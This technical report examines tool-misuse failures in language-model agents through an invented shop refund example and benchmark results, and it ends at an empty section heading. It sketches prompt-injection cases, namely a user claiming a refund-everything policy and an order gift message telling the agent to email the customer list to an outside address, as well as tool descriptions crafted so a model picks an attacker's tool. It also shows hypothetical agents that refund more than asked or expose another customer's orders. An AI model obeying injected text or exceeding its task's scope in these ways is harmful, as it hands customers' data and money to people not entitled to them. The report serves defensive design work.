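# Tool-misuse failures in language-model agents: wrong tool, wrong arguments, excessive scope, confused deputy and resource exhaustion

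## How an agent calls a tool, and five ways the call can go wrong

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a software loop that lets it call tools and read what they return. A tool is a function or service, such as a payment service, a database, an email account or a command shell. Many tool calls have side effects, meaning lasting changes outside the conversation, such as moving money out of an account or deleting a file. This report covers five classes of tool misuse, or calls that go wrong: the wrong tool, wrong arguments, excessive scope, the confused deputy (a program that uses its own authority for a party who lacks it) and resource exhaustion.

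An invented example makes the classes easier to tell apart. An online shop runs a support agent with four tools: `search_orders`, `issue_refund`, `cancel_order` and `send_email`. A customer, Priya, bought a £12 mug and a £48 teapot in one order, with a single payment of £60. The mug arrived chipped and the teapot hasn't shipped yet. Priya asks for her money back on the mug. The agent should issue one refund of £12 and perhaps send an email to confirm it.

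### One call from start to finish

The first decisions come before Priya types anything. For each tool, the shop's developer writes a name, a description and a schema, which is the formal description of which arguments the tool takes and of what type. For refunds it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order, in full or in part",
  "inputSchema": {
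    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "description": "In pence. Omit to refund everything."
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The layout follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Agentic AI Foundation), and by July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The two rules about `amount` are also realistic. In *Refund and cancel payments*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, the amount is a whole number in the currency's smallest unit, and a request that omits it refunds the whole payment.

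These definitions then enter the model's context, the text it works from. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains that OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the block of standing instructions ahead of the conversation, and bills them as input tokens. What the model knows about a tool therefore depends on whoever wrote its definition, and there are few checks on whether the definition is accurate. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, though, tells client software to distrust notes on how a tool behaves unless they come from a server the client trusts. It also lets a server list only the tools that a caller's permissions cover.

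Next the model selects a tool. By default, OpenAI lets the model choose whether to call no tool, one or several, though the developer can force a particular tool or restrict the model to a subset. For Priya's request, a sensible first choice is `search_orders`, which returns her order number, 5512. The model then outputs a call to `issue_refund` with two values, "5512" and 1200. No money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own"; the model emits a structured request, and other software has to act on it. The model doesn't have to supply every value. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments their code already has, and gives the example of a refund function with no parameters, where the code supplies the order number.

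The runtime, the ordinary software that receives the call and executes it, checks the call against the schema. OpenAI offers a strict mode in which the model's output reliably follows the schema from the start, but MCP still requires servers to validate every input. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error. A value out of range produces an execution error, which the client should return to the model so that it can try again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude models make two or three such corrections before apologising to the user. These checks cover only form. The order number must be a string and the amount a whole number of at least 1, so both 1200 and 12 pass.

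A valid call still needs permission to run. The client software, rather than the model, normally supplies this by attaching a credential, often a bearer token, a string that gives access to whoever holds it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) rules, the client must send the token with every web request, and the server must confirm that the token is meant for it and should refuse a token whose permissions don't cover the operation. These rules are optional, and tool servers on the user's own machine usually take credentials from their local environment instead.

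In practice, the credential also determines whose permissions apply. A principal is a person, organisation or program on whose behalf an action takes place and whose permissions should govern it. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* page describes two arrangements: a sign-in for software that acts for a particular Stripe user, and an "agent API key" for an application that needs independent, persistent access. Priya has no Stripe account with the shop's payments in it, so the shop's agent will hold the shop's key. Priya and the shop are therefore both principals. Priya makes the request, but the call runs with the shop's permissions, and the key contains no information about Priya.

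A person can still stop the call. MCP recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny any tool call. Stripe marks refunds on its server for human confirmation, and the sample refund agent in Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* pauses before every refund until a person approves it. The payment service then applies its own limits. Stripe's *Create a refund* reference lists an error for attempts to refund more than remains on the charge, and the money can go back only to the original payment method.

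The result returns to the model as more text. In the loop Anthropic describes, the application sends a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's call and the tool's result, and repeats this as long as the model keeps responding with tool calls. The model therefore largely decides when to stop. Anthropic caps the number of iterations for tools that run on its own servers, such as web search. The loop it sketches for a developer's own tools has no cap, so the shop has one only if its developer adds it.

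In these steps, only the model and a human approver can compare the call with what Priya asked for, and the model does so in the sense that its output depends on her message. The other checks cover format, identity and fixed limits.

### Five failures and the questions that catch them

Suppose the model answers Priya's message with a call to `cancel_order`. The tool exists, 5512 is a valid order number and the shop's key covers cancellations, so the runtime cancels the order, even though Priya still wanted the teapot.

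The model might instead pick `issue_refund` and pass 12. The field expects pence, so Priya gets 12p instead of £12. The opposite mistake, passing 120,000 (£1,200), would fail because Stripe won't refund more than the £60 charge. That limit doesn't catch refunds that are too small.

In another run the agent refunds the whole £60. It calls the right tool with valid values, but refunds £48 more than the task required. An agent's granted scope is everything its tools and credentials allow it to do, and its exercised scope is what it actually does in a given task. Here both are too wide. The agent refunded too much, and its key can refund any payment the shop has taken, although this task needed only one. The granted scope would be too wide even if the agent had refunded exactly £12.

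Then Priya types in the email address of another customer, Tom, and asks what he has ordered. The agent calls `search_orders` with the shop's key, which can read every order, and Tom's purchases and home address appear in Priya's chat. Every permission check passed because the shop is allowed to see Tom's orders, even though Priya isn't. The Model Context Protocol guidance makes a related point about handles, the identifiers that a server gives out for stored items such as shopping baskets: "a handle is a name, not a capability". The server should check the caller's authorization every time, even when the caller has the right identifier. In this shop, that check would still let the request through, because the caller is an agent with the shop's key. The request would also have to show the order system that it came from Priya.

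Last, the £12 refund times out and the agent keeps retrying, making 400 attempts in all. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that a client can attach an idempotency key, a unique string that lets Stripe recognise a repeated request and return the first result without acting again. If all 400 attempts carry the same key, Priya receives £12 once. If each attempt has a new key, and the timeouts concealed refunds that had gone through, five refunds of £12 use up the £60 and the other 395 calls return errors. Either way, the shop pays for about 400 rounds of the loop.

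Each failure corresponds to a question that a developer can put to any tool call:

1. Is this the right tool? (wrong tool)
2. Are the values right? (wrong arguments)
3. Does the action, or the permission behind it, exceed the task? (excessive scope)
4. Whose authority is the agent using, and does the person asking have that authority? (confused deputy)
5. How much is the agent consuming, compared with what the task warrants? (resource exhaustion)

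A single call can fail several of these questions. Suppose the model transposes two digits, sends order number 5521 and leaves out the amount. Order 5521 belongs to Tom, and the runtime refunds all of it to Tom's card. The order number is wrong. The refund covers far more than a £12 mug, and it was possible only because the key covers every customer. Priya also had no authority over Tom's payment. If the agent then repeats the call fifty times because Priya's refund still hasn't appeared, it fails the fifth question as well.

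Most earlier lists of tool-call errors come from work on reliability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, recounts the seven types in ToolScan, a 2024 benchmark: too few calls, wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, repeated calls, invented function names and badly formatted output. These fit the first, second and fifth questions reasonably well, but none concerns permission or authority. The call that exposed Tom's orders would count as correct on all seven, so a good score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that an agent is safe to connect to a shop's order system.

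### The class of a failure and its cause

The five questions classify a failure by what was wrong with the call, not why it went wrong, and the same call can have different causes. With the £60 refund, for example, Priya's message may have been clear and the model left out the amount, which is a model error. Priya may instead have written "my order came broken, please refund it", which is an unclear request. The developer may have given `issue_refund` no amount field, so that every refund is a full one, which is bad configuration. Or Priya may be an attacker trying to get a teapot for free.

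Published work supports separating an error's type from its cause. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent errors into five types by the stage at which they occur, and separately lists eighteen triggering causes, including incomplete goals and ambiguous wording. Albayaydh and colleagues draw a similar contrast between ToolScan, which describes what is wrong in the agent's output, and a benchmark that describes what was missing from the user's request. On that benchmark, models that lacked a required value tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking for it. The resulting call has a wrong argument, caused at least partly by the incomplete request.

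The distinction matters in practice because some controls work whatever the cause. A runtime that blocks any refund above the item's price stops the £60 refund whether the model made a mistake, Priya was vague or someone was cheating. A clearer tool description helps with some of those causes but does little against a determined cheat.

Attackers can use prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow their instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation. Priya, for example, might write that the shop's new policy is to refund every order in full and that the agent must comply at once. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an incoming email or the result of a tool call. For example, an order record might include a gift message with an instruction to email the shop's customer list to an outside address. The loop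 adds that message to the model's context with the rest of the record, and the model may follow the instruction in its next tool call. Stripe warns developers about indirect injection when they use its server alongside others, because text from one server can influence calls to another.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This report classes it as a cause of the five failures rather than a sixth type. Injected text can lead an agent to call the wrong tool, pass a wrong value, do more than the task requires, misuse the shop's authority or enter an endless loop. All five failures also happen without an attacker. Priya's 12p refund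 came from a tool description that left out the word "pence", so a filter that searches for hostile instructions would not have caught it.

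## Choosing the wrong tool

A model can get the choice of tool wrong in four ways. It can pick a real tool that doesn't suit the request, as when the shop's agent cancels Priya's order instead of refunding the mug. It can invent a plausible-sounding tool, such as `refund_item`, that it hasn't been given. It can call a tool when the request needs none, for example by searching Priya's orders when she asks what "stoneware" means. Or it can skip a call it needed and tell Priya that the teapot will arrive on Thursday without looking anything up.

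Published error rates often combine two errors: choosing a tool that doesn't exist and choosing an irrelevant one. Lin and colleagues, for instance, call both "tool selection hallucination", although they have very different consequences for the shop.

### From a catalogue to one tool

The shop has only four tools, so it can give the model every tool's definition, but larger businesses have too many to do this. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a single security product at Alibaba Cloud that needs more than 900 tools. In its measurements, roughly 600 to 800 tools fill the context window of even models that can take in a million tokens. Large systems therefore use retrieval software to search the catalogue and produce a shortlist, and the model picks from that.

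Retrieval usually works by similarity. The software turns the request and each tool description into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and keeps the tools closest to the request. Li and colleagues also match individual words, because tool names often describe what the tool does. With catalogues of thousands of tools, their top 15 suggestions contained 98% of the tools that requests needed.

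Selecting tools by similarity works poorly when the tools resemble one another. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, gives the example of two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different input assumptions. As a library grows, near-duplicates like these can push the right tool off the shortlist. If the right tool makes the shortlist, its near-duplicates probably do too, and the model has to distinguish them using a few lines of text.

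A model writes a tool's name the same way it writes any other text, so its choice depends on habits from training as well as on the list of tools it is given. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured these habits by giving six open models no list and asking them, ten times per request, which tool they would call. The most common answer made up 61% to 78% of replies, depending on the model. When the researchers then supplied lists, a small Llama model chose wrongly about 5% of the time if the right tool matched the habit. If the right tool had an unfamiliar name and a reworded description, the error rate was 18% for the requests with the weakest habits and 79% for those with the strongest.

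More recent models have a milder version of the same problem. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol and three other strong models about 1,000 requests, each with at most ten tools to choose from. With the original tool names, GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong or non-existent tool 3.9% of the time. The researchers then renamed the correct tool but kept its description. For example, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch` but was still described as "Send an email to a recipient". GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate rose to 19.6%, and the other three models' error rates rose from 4.9–8.6% to 25.6–31.4%.

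These figures are the closest to the current frontier, but all four models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Reasoning may not fix the problem. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) argues that training models to reason better makes them hallucinate tools more.

### Long menus and clashing servers

Models make more mistakes when they have more tools to choose from. When Li and colleagues gave models more cloud tools, the models picked unsuitable ones more often, and the share of requests on which they called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. *JTPRO* (2026) compared lists of 500 and 1,000 tools and found that the extra errors came mainly from choosing the wrong tool; models that chose the right one still filled in its arguments well. In *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), lengthening a shortlist from 10 items to 100 cut accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points, even though the longer list almost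 always contained a right answer.

Tool menus can also grow without anyone planning it, because one agent can connect to several tool servers whose developers work independently. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective when they are present together. Its example is an agent team that can reach the code-hosting site GitHub through a web browser, a command line or a dedicated tool server. The team has to choose between the three for every GitHub task, and they don't share state, so switching to another branch of the code in the browser doesn't switch it in the command line.

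To see how common the conditions for this are, the Microsoft researchers launched and catalogued 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries. Most offered four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. They found 775 tools whose names collided. The most common shared name was `search`, which 32 servers used. MCP had no formal namespaces to mark which server a name belongs to, so an agent connected to two of those servers can't tell their `search` tools apart by name. OpenAI's agent software raises an error when names collide, and Anthropic's Claude Code adds a prefix to each name. Neither helps much with names that are similar but not identical, such as `web_search`, `search_web` and `websearch`, which all appeared in the survey.

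The survey counted cases where agents could confuse tools, but it didn't measure how often they actually call the wrong `search`. Many agents will never connect to two servers that clash.

### Unneeded and missing calls

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a benchmark presented at a machine-learning workshop in July 2026, provides the best evidence on when models call tools at all. It has 1,000 single-turn tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, and each field has nine tools. The model needs a tool in 750 of the tasks. The other 250 are controls that the model should answer directly, even though the same tools are available.

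The tool-required tasks are traps. Each tool returns a made-up value that contradicts what a model might remember, such as an unexpected share price, so an answer from memory gives itself away. A rule-based program and two language models then label each run, and the majority decides. There are four failure labels:

- **Tool-Skip:** the model needed a tool but made no valid call.
- **Result-Ignore:** it made the call but didn't use the result.
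- **Output-Fabrication:** it made the call and added invented details.
- **Unnecessary-Tool-Use:** it called a tool on a control task.

Soni reports full results for 19 models. The main score is the clean-use rate, the share of tool-required tasks on which the model called the expected tool and used what came back. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Clean use | Tool-Skip | Unnecessary-Tool-Use | Control tasks correct |
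|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 0.81% | 97.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 0.00% | 98.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 77.73% | 8.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 98.39% | 0.00% |

Grok-4.3 had the best clean-use rate, though its lead over the runner-up, another Grok model, was within the margin of error. Most of Grok-4.3's failures on these tasks were skipped calls, in which the model answered without using a tool, and the same was true of nearly every model in the study.

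The two Llama models behaved differently. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are about the same size, but their scores on control tasks were 89 percentage points apart, because the Llama model called a tool on more than three-quarters of them. Soni calls this pattern "Always-Call" and attributes it to model family and training rather than size. The name is slightly misleading, since Llama-3.1-70B also failed to make a valid call on 24% of the tasks that needed one, so it seems to have been bad at telling the two kinds of task apart.

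ToolFailBench has no label for calling a tool that exists but doesn't suit the task. A model that called the wrong one of its nine tools would most likely be counted under Result-Ignore, because its answer would lack the expected value. The benchmark is therefore much more useful for studying unneeded and missing calls than for studying the mistake that cancelled Priya's order.

### Why an invented name usually fails safely

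When the model calls `refund_item`, the runtime looks up the name, finds nothing and returns an error. No money moves, and the log records what went wrong. But the call to `cancel_order` passes every check. The tool cancels the order and returns a success message, which gives the model no sign of a mistake. Errors that look more foolish, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, are often less dangerous because ordinary software can detect them.

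A failed call can be safe and still waste steps and tokens. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found 9,595 calls that relied on something that wasn't there in 4,398 runs of a coding agent. Where the agent recovered, it took a median of three further steps and 22,400 tokens. Most of these calls involved missing files or code modules rather than invented tools, so the count doesn't measure how often agents make up tool names, but recovering from an invented tool probably takes a similar amount of work. Recovery also carries a risk, because an agent that has just learned that `refund_item` doesn't exist will look for the nearest tool that does, and that might be `cancel_order`.

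An invented ability is harder to catch when the model never tries to call it. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting hallucinations in agents' answers, labels replies "Missing Tool" when they offer or claim an action that no available tool can perform. If the shop's agent tells Priya that it has booked a courier to collect the mug, the runtime has no call to reject, and Priya stays home for a courier who isn't coming. Soni saw something similar in a small model left out of the main results. It made no valid calls on the tasks that required a tool, but several of its answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values.

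### Descriptions written to win the choice

The causes so far have been accidental, but an attacker who runs a tool server can also write tool descriptions to get the model to choose that server's tools. Suppose the shop connects its agent to an outside parcel-tracking service, and the service adds a tool called `issue_order_refund`, described as the recommended way to refund any customer. If the model picks it, Priya's order details go to the attacker, who can send back a fake confirmation. The description can work just by promoting the tool, without a hidden command.

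Qi and colleagues added two or three lookalike tools to each menu, with names close to familiar ones and descriptions that only partly fitted the request. GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate rose from 3.9% to 13.6%, and the three other strong models reached between 16.3% and 20.3%. The test involved no attacker, and the lookalikes were honestly described. An attacker could claim a perfect fit, so a deliberate attempt may well have a larger effect, though the experiment can't show how much larger.

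Microsoft notes that servers can change the tools they list at any time, so checking a server once, before connecting to it, isn't enough. A developer can store the approved definitions and block any tool whose text has changed until someone has read it again. Putting the server's name in front of each tool's name also makes it harder to mistake a lookalike from the parcel service for the shop's own tool. These steps don't help if the reviewer approves a misleading description.

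### Signals that the choice was wrong

An unknown tool name is the easiest signal to detect, since the runtime needs only a simple lookup. Shan and colleagues extended the idea with a program that checks, before a coding agent's action runs, whether the files, modules and arguments it refers to exist. Its alarms were correct 94% of the time. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and outperformed the best language-model judge in their comparison, which took almost 18 seconds. After receiving the warning, agents corrected at least 95% of the faulty calls.

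Errors from the tools themselves are a less dependable signal. MCP has a flag for reporting failure, but many servers don't set it. In Microsoft's survey, a language model judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results with no error flag described an error in their text. A monitor that counts only flagged errors would miss these.

Unneeded calls are easiest to find in testing, where the developer knows which requests need no tool. *The Reasoning Trap* uses two related but stricter tests. In one, the agent has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the agent should say that it can't do the task, and any attempted call counts as a failure. The shop could run a few dozen such requests whenever it changes its model or its tools.

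Missing calls can be detected from the log. If a reply to Priya contains a delivery date but the log has no call to `search_orders`, the agent made up the date.

The hardest wrong choice to detect is a tool that exists but doesn't suit the task. Many agents write a short plan before they act, and software can check whether the tool call matches that plan. For example, a plan to "refund the mug" followed by a call to `cancel_order` is a mismatch. This check needs either a table of which tools fit which kinds of step or a second model to judge the match. It fails if the agent misunderstood the request, because the plan is then wrong too and the call matches it. Still, when a call passes every other check, a mismatch with the plan may be the only warning before the action runs.

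### What reduces the errors

Shorter menus help, provided that the right tool stays on them. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, tested several ways of trimming a 100-tool menu on 102 calendar, email and file tasks with four models:

| What the model sees at each step | Tools visible (average) | Tasks completed | Wrong-tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
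| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Tools whose inputs are already known | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 |
| Next tool on the shortest route to the goal | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

The last row is Babu and Iyer's own method. A developer records what each tool requires and produces, and software works out the shortest chain of tools from what the agent knows to what the user wants. In the shop, a refund requires an order number and `search_orders` produces one, so the agent would see only `search_orders` at first and only `issue_refund` after that. The score is impressive, but it mainly reflects the planning software, because a model that sees one tool can hardly choose the wrong one. The benchmark also gave that software correct records and a clearly defined goal. The tasks were synthetic and the models are no longer recent. One of them, Claude Sonnet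 4, completed every task even with all 100 tools visible.

The keyword rows are perhaps more useful to an ordinary developer, because they show that a bad shortlist is worse than none. Models in the test were instructed to choose exactly one visible tool, so an error was certain whenever the right one was missing. Retrieving tools by meaning can work better than matching keywords. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), which used 121 tools, the closest match was correct 92.1% of the time. A menu containing only that match would still offer the wrong tool for the other 7.9% of requests.

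When no available tool suits a request, the model needs permission to decline to call one. Qi and colleagues tested two small open models on 348 tasks with no suitable tool, and the models called one anyway in 41.3% and 37.4% of cases. A developer can make tool calls optional, tell the model when to answer directly, and provide an alternative, such as a tool that passes the conversation to a member of staff. ToolFailBench included instructions on when to answer directly, and 17 of the 19 models made unneeded calls on fewer than 2% of control tasks. There was no comparison run without those instructions, so how much they contributed is unknown.

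Opinions differ on whether a tool's name or its description matters more. Sam Partee, head of engineering at the tool company Arcade.dev, argues for descriptions in a talk summarised in the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Tool Abstraction Problem*. In Arcade's own tests, rewriting descriptions alone cut errors roughly tenfold. Qi and colleagues found that, for GPT-6.1 Sol, an unfamiliar name caused more errors (19.6%) than an unfamiliar description (9.1%). The two findings are compatible because Arcade was improving descriptions that could be bad, while Qi and colleagues replaced accurate descriptions with other accurate ones. It is sensible to give a tool a plain, familiar name, distinct from its neighbours, and a description that states when to use it and when not to. *JTPRO*, which optimises the agent's instructions and its tool definitions together, raised the overall success of OpenAI's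 o3-mini by 13.2 percentage points on a 1,000-tool menu.

Sources disagree more sharply over how much one tool should do. Partee advises building tools around whole tasks and warns against generating them automatically from a company's existing programming interface, because agents are unreliable at chaining many small calls. Li and colleagues do what Partee warns against, turning each operation into one tool, because they consider narrow tools less ambiguous. Neither source compares the two designs directly. For a small shop, Partee's advice looks better because a `refund_damaged_item` tool that finds the order and works out the price would spare the agent several choices. But a cloud provider with tens of thousands of operations can hardly write a tool for every task its customers might think of.

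Changing the model has had mixed results. Qi and colleagues reproduced five published methods for reducing tool hallucination on two small open models. The methods cut errors by an average of 8 percentage points on the menus used for tuning, but increased them by a total of 13.5 points across five altered versions of those menus. None of the methods lowered the overall average. They appear to strengthen the model's existing habits, which helps only while the tools keep their familiar names. The researchers' own method detects a conflict between habit and menu, then increases the model's attention to the menu. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it cut errors from 31.4% to 4.3% after tools were renamed, but only from 20.3% to 14.1% with lookalike tools. It also needs access to the model's internal computations, which a company that rents its model from a commercial provider doesn't have. The company can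 still rerun its own tests, with its own tool names, each time it renames or adds a tool.

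## Filling in the wrong arguments

An agent that has chosen the right tool can still get its arguments wrong. The runtime rejects some mistakes, such as a missing order number. Others pass the schema check, such as the amount of 12 that got Priya 12p instead of £12. As with wrong tools, the errors that pass are usually more harmful.

### What the schema rejects and what it lets through

Here are six faulty attempts to refund £12 for Priya's mug, using the definition of `issue_refund` given earlier:

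| Arguments | Error | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `amount`: 1200 | No order number | Rejected |
| `order_id`: 5512 (a number), `amount`: 1200 | Wrong type | Rejected |
| `order_id`: "5512", `amount`: 12 | Wrong unit | Refunds 12p |
| `order_id`: "5521", `amount`: 1200 | Wrong order | Refunds £12 to Tom |
| `order_id`: "5512" | Amount left out | Refunds £60 |
| `order_id`: "5512", `refund_amount`: 1200 | Wrong name | Refunds £60 |

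The call in the last row passes validation because JSON Schema, the standard behind these definitions, permits extra fields unless the developer forbids them, and the shop's definition doesn't. A tool that ignores unknown fields then ignores `refund_amount` and refunds everything. Adding `"additionalProperties": false` to the definition would cause the call to be rejected.

Research on tool calls has long separated errors of form from errors of content. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle tool errors, distinguishes wrong parameter keys from wrong parameter values. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists seven error types, three of which concern arguments: wrong names, wrong types and wrong values. One model used the wrong name, writing `releasestart` where the tool expected `startyear`. Another used the wrong type, sending the text "True" instead of the Boolean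 value true. GPT-3.5 used the wrong value when it was asked for jokes about food and requested jokes about the workplace.

ToolScan tested 13 models on 150 queries, and an early version of GPT-4 did best. About 6% of its calls had a wrong argument name, 7% a wrong type and 6% a wrong value. Weaker models did much worse, and 79% of Mistral-7B's calls had wrong values. The wrong-value category also includes missing required arguments, which a schema check would catch. Constrained decoding can prevent almost all wrong names and types, which leaves wrong values as the main problem.

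### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding stops a model from writing a malformed call in the first place. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested two programs that do this, Outlines and XGrammar. They differ in detail, but the process is roughly this:

1. Before the model starts, the software converts the schema into a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the output.
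2. The model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero.
4. The model takes its next token from those that remain, and the process repeats until the call is complete.

Suppose the model has just written `"amount":`. The schema requires a whole number of at least 1, so the software removes letters, quotation marks and minus signs. The model writes 12. It can now end the number or add two zeros to make 1200. Both are valid, so the software removes neither and only rescales the remaining probabilities. If ending the number was three times as likely as adding the zeros, it still is. The price of the mug isn't in the schema, so no rule derived from the schema can favour 1200.

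Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the same limit when testing three open models on simple calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, with and without constrained decoding. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote well-formed calls every time without the constraint, and adding it left their shares of correct calls unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised the share of well-formed calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52% to 57.5%. Verma suggests that this gain came from calls that had the right content but a faulty format.

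The constraint repaired only some of the errors made by Chavan's small models. Two models wrote prices from a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and the constraint produced the correct number. Another model, asked to send an email, wrote a valid call whose message read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The benchmark gave it full marks because it checked only that a message was present. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) lists other errors that remain, including choosing the wrong option from those permitted and leaving out an optional value that the request implied.

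Constrained decoding can also make values worse. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a small Qwen model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt merely asked for the right format, every call was valid and 91.5% were correct. With constrained decoding, every call was still valid but only 48% were correct. For example, the model booked 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, though the date, time, attendee and topic were all correct. Wrong durations alone accounted for 102 of the 104 failures with constrained decoding.

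The size of this effect varies a lot. On school mathematics problems, Verma found that constraining the output cost Llama-3.1-8B 25.3 percentage points of accuracy, while Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2. One of Ray's models improved under the constraint because its unconstrained output was so often malformed. These are all small models, and frontier models may lose much less accuracy. Ray recommends letting a small model work out the answer freely, then having ordinary code put it into the required format. A developer can check whether this is worthwhile by running the same test calls with and without the constraint.

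Constrained decoding also prevents the model from omitting a required field, so the model has to write something even if it lacks the value.

### Where wrong values come from

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied how wrong arguments depend on what the model reads. They first examined runs of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, and found five types of failure:

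- **Missing information:** the model leaves out an argument that the task needs.
- **Redundant information:** it adds a restriction that the user never mentioned, such as limiting a job search to the United States.
- **Hallucination name:** it invents an argument name.
- **Task deviation:** it supplies a value that doesn't fit the request, such as the wrong country.
- **Specification mismatch:** it supplies a value that breaks the documented type, range or format.

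A strict schema catches invented names, missing required arguments and many specification mismatches. Task deviation and redundant information usually pass.

The researchers then took 600 runs for each of four models, treated the original behaviour as correct, and altered the model's input in 15 ways. Six changes affected the tool's documentation, for example by deleting descriptions or stating the wrong data type. Four affected the user's request, including deleting its first or last value. Five affected the results that tools returned, for example by renaming fields or breaking the JSON format. This table gives the share of runs with each failure after three of the changes:

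| Model | Task deviation, first value deleted from request | Task deviation, wrong type in documentation | Specification mismatch, wrong type in documentation | Task deviation, result fields renamed in camel case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.2% | 46.0% | 23.2% | 19.0% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 55.2% | 37.8% | 21.5% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.3% | 49.0% | 24.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 41.7% | 14.2% | 20.5% | 6.8% |

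Deleting a value from the request hurt performance most. The models often made up a replacement and called the tool anyway. The tests were single-turn, so the models could not ask the user for the missing value. Some runs still succeeded because the request contained the same information elsewhere or because the agent found another tool that could look it up.

The camel-case change in the last column only alters how a field name looks, as in `orderId` for `order_id`, so it should have little effect. About a fifth of the GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini runs still deviated from the original, so part of those two models' failure rate in the other columns is probably ordinary variation between runs.

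Invented argument names stayed below 4% for every model and every change, and Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to the models themselves. Deleting descriptions of required arguments caused more omissions, which reached 22% for ToolLLaMA-v2. Changes to tool results had a smaller effect overall. All four models are old, so the relative importance of the causes is more likely to still hold than the exact rates. The results suggest that the shop should check the documentation first, because a wrong or missing note about pence can affect every refund.

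### Errors in a chain of calls

Even a low error rate becomes a problem in a long task. Suppose a task needs 20 calls, each call is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and none are corrected. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 95% per call, that chance would be 36%, and at 99.9% it would be 98%.

Real errors aren't independent. A model that mistakes pounds for pence in one refund will probably do it in the next. If each call is right 98% of the time, the chance of a perfect run could be between 60% and 98%. It is 60% if no run contains more than one error, and 98% if the errors always occur together, so that a few runs go completely wrong and the rest are perfect.

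Retries improve the odds only if something detects the error. Let *d* be the share of errors that the runtime or tool detects, and *r* the share of those that the model then corrects. The chance that a call ends up right is

0.98 + 0.02 × *d* × *r*

If the software detects half the errors and the model corrects all of those, the chance of correct arguments is 99% per call and about 82% across 20 independent calls. If the software detects nine in ten and the model again corrects them all, the chances are 99.8% and 96%. If every error is a valid but wrong value that nothing detects, *d* is zero and the chance for all 20 calls stays at 67%, however many retries the developer allows.

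The wording of the error message affects *r*. Kokane and colleagues gave models specific feedback on failed calls, such as a list of the available arguments or a field's required type. This raised success rates, while models without the feedback often repeated their mistakes. But the feedback covered only format, names and types, so it couldn't have corrected GPT-3.5's request for the wrong jokes.

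A vague error message can even push a model towards a valid but wrong value. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, a user wanted worldwide search trends for Bitcoin. The model set the region to "world", and the tool returned an error saying that value wasn't supported. The model tried "COUNTRY", then "US", and stopped when both failed. If "US" had worked, the user would have received American figures instead of worldwide ones. A better message would list the accepted regions and explain how to request worldwide results.

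### The deleted drive

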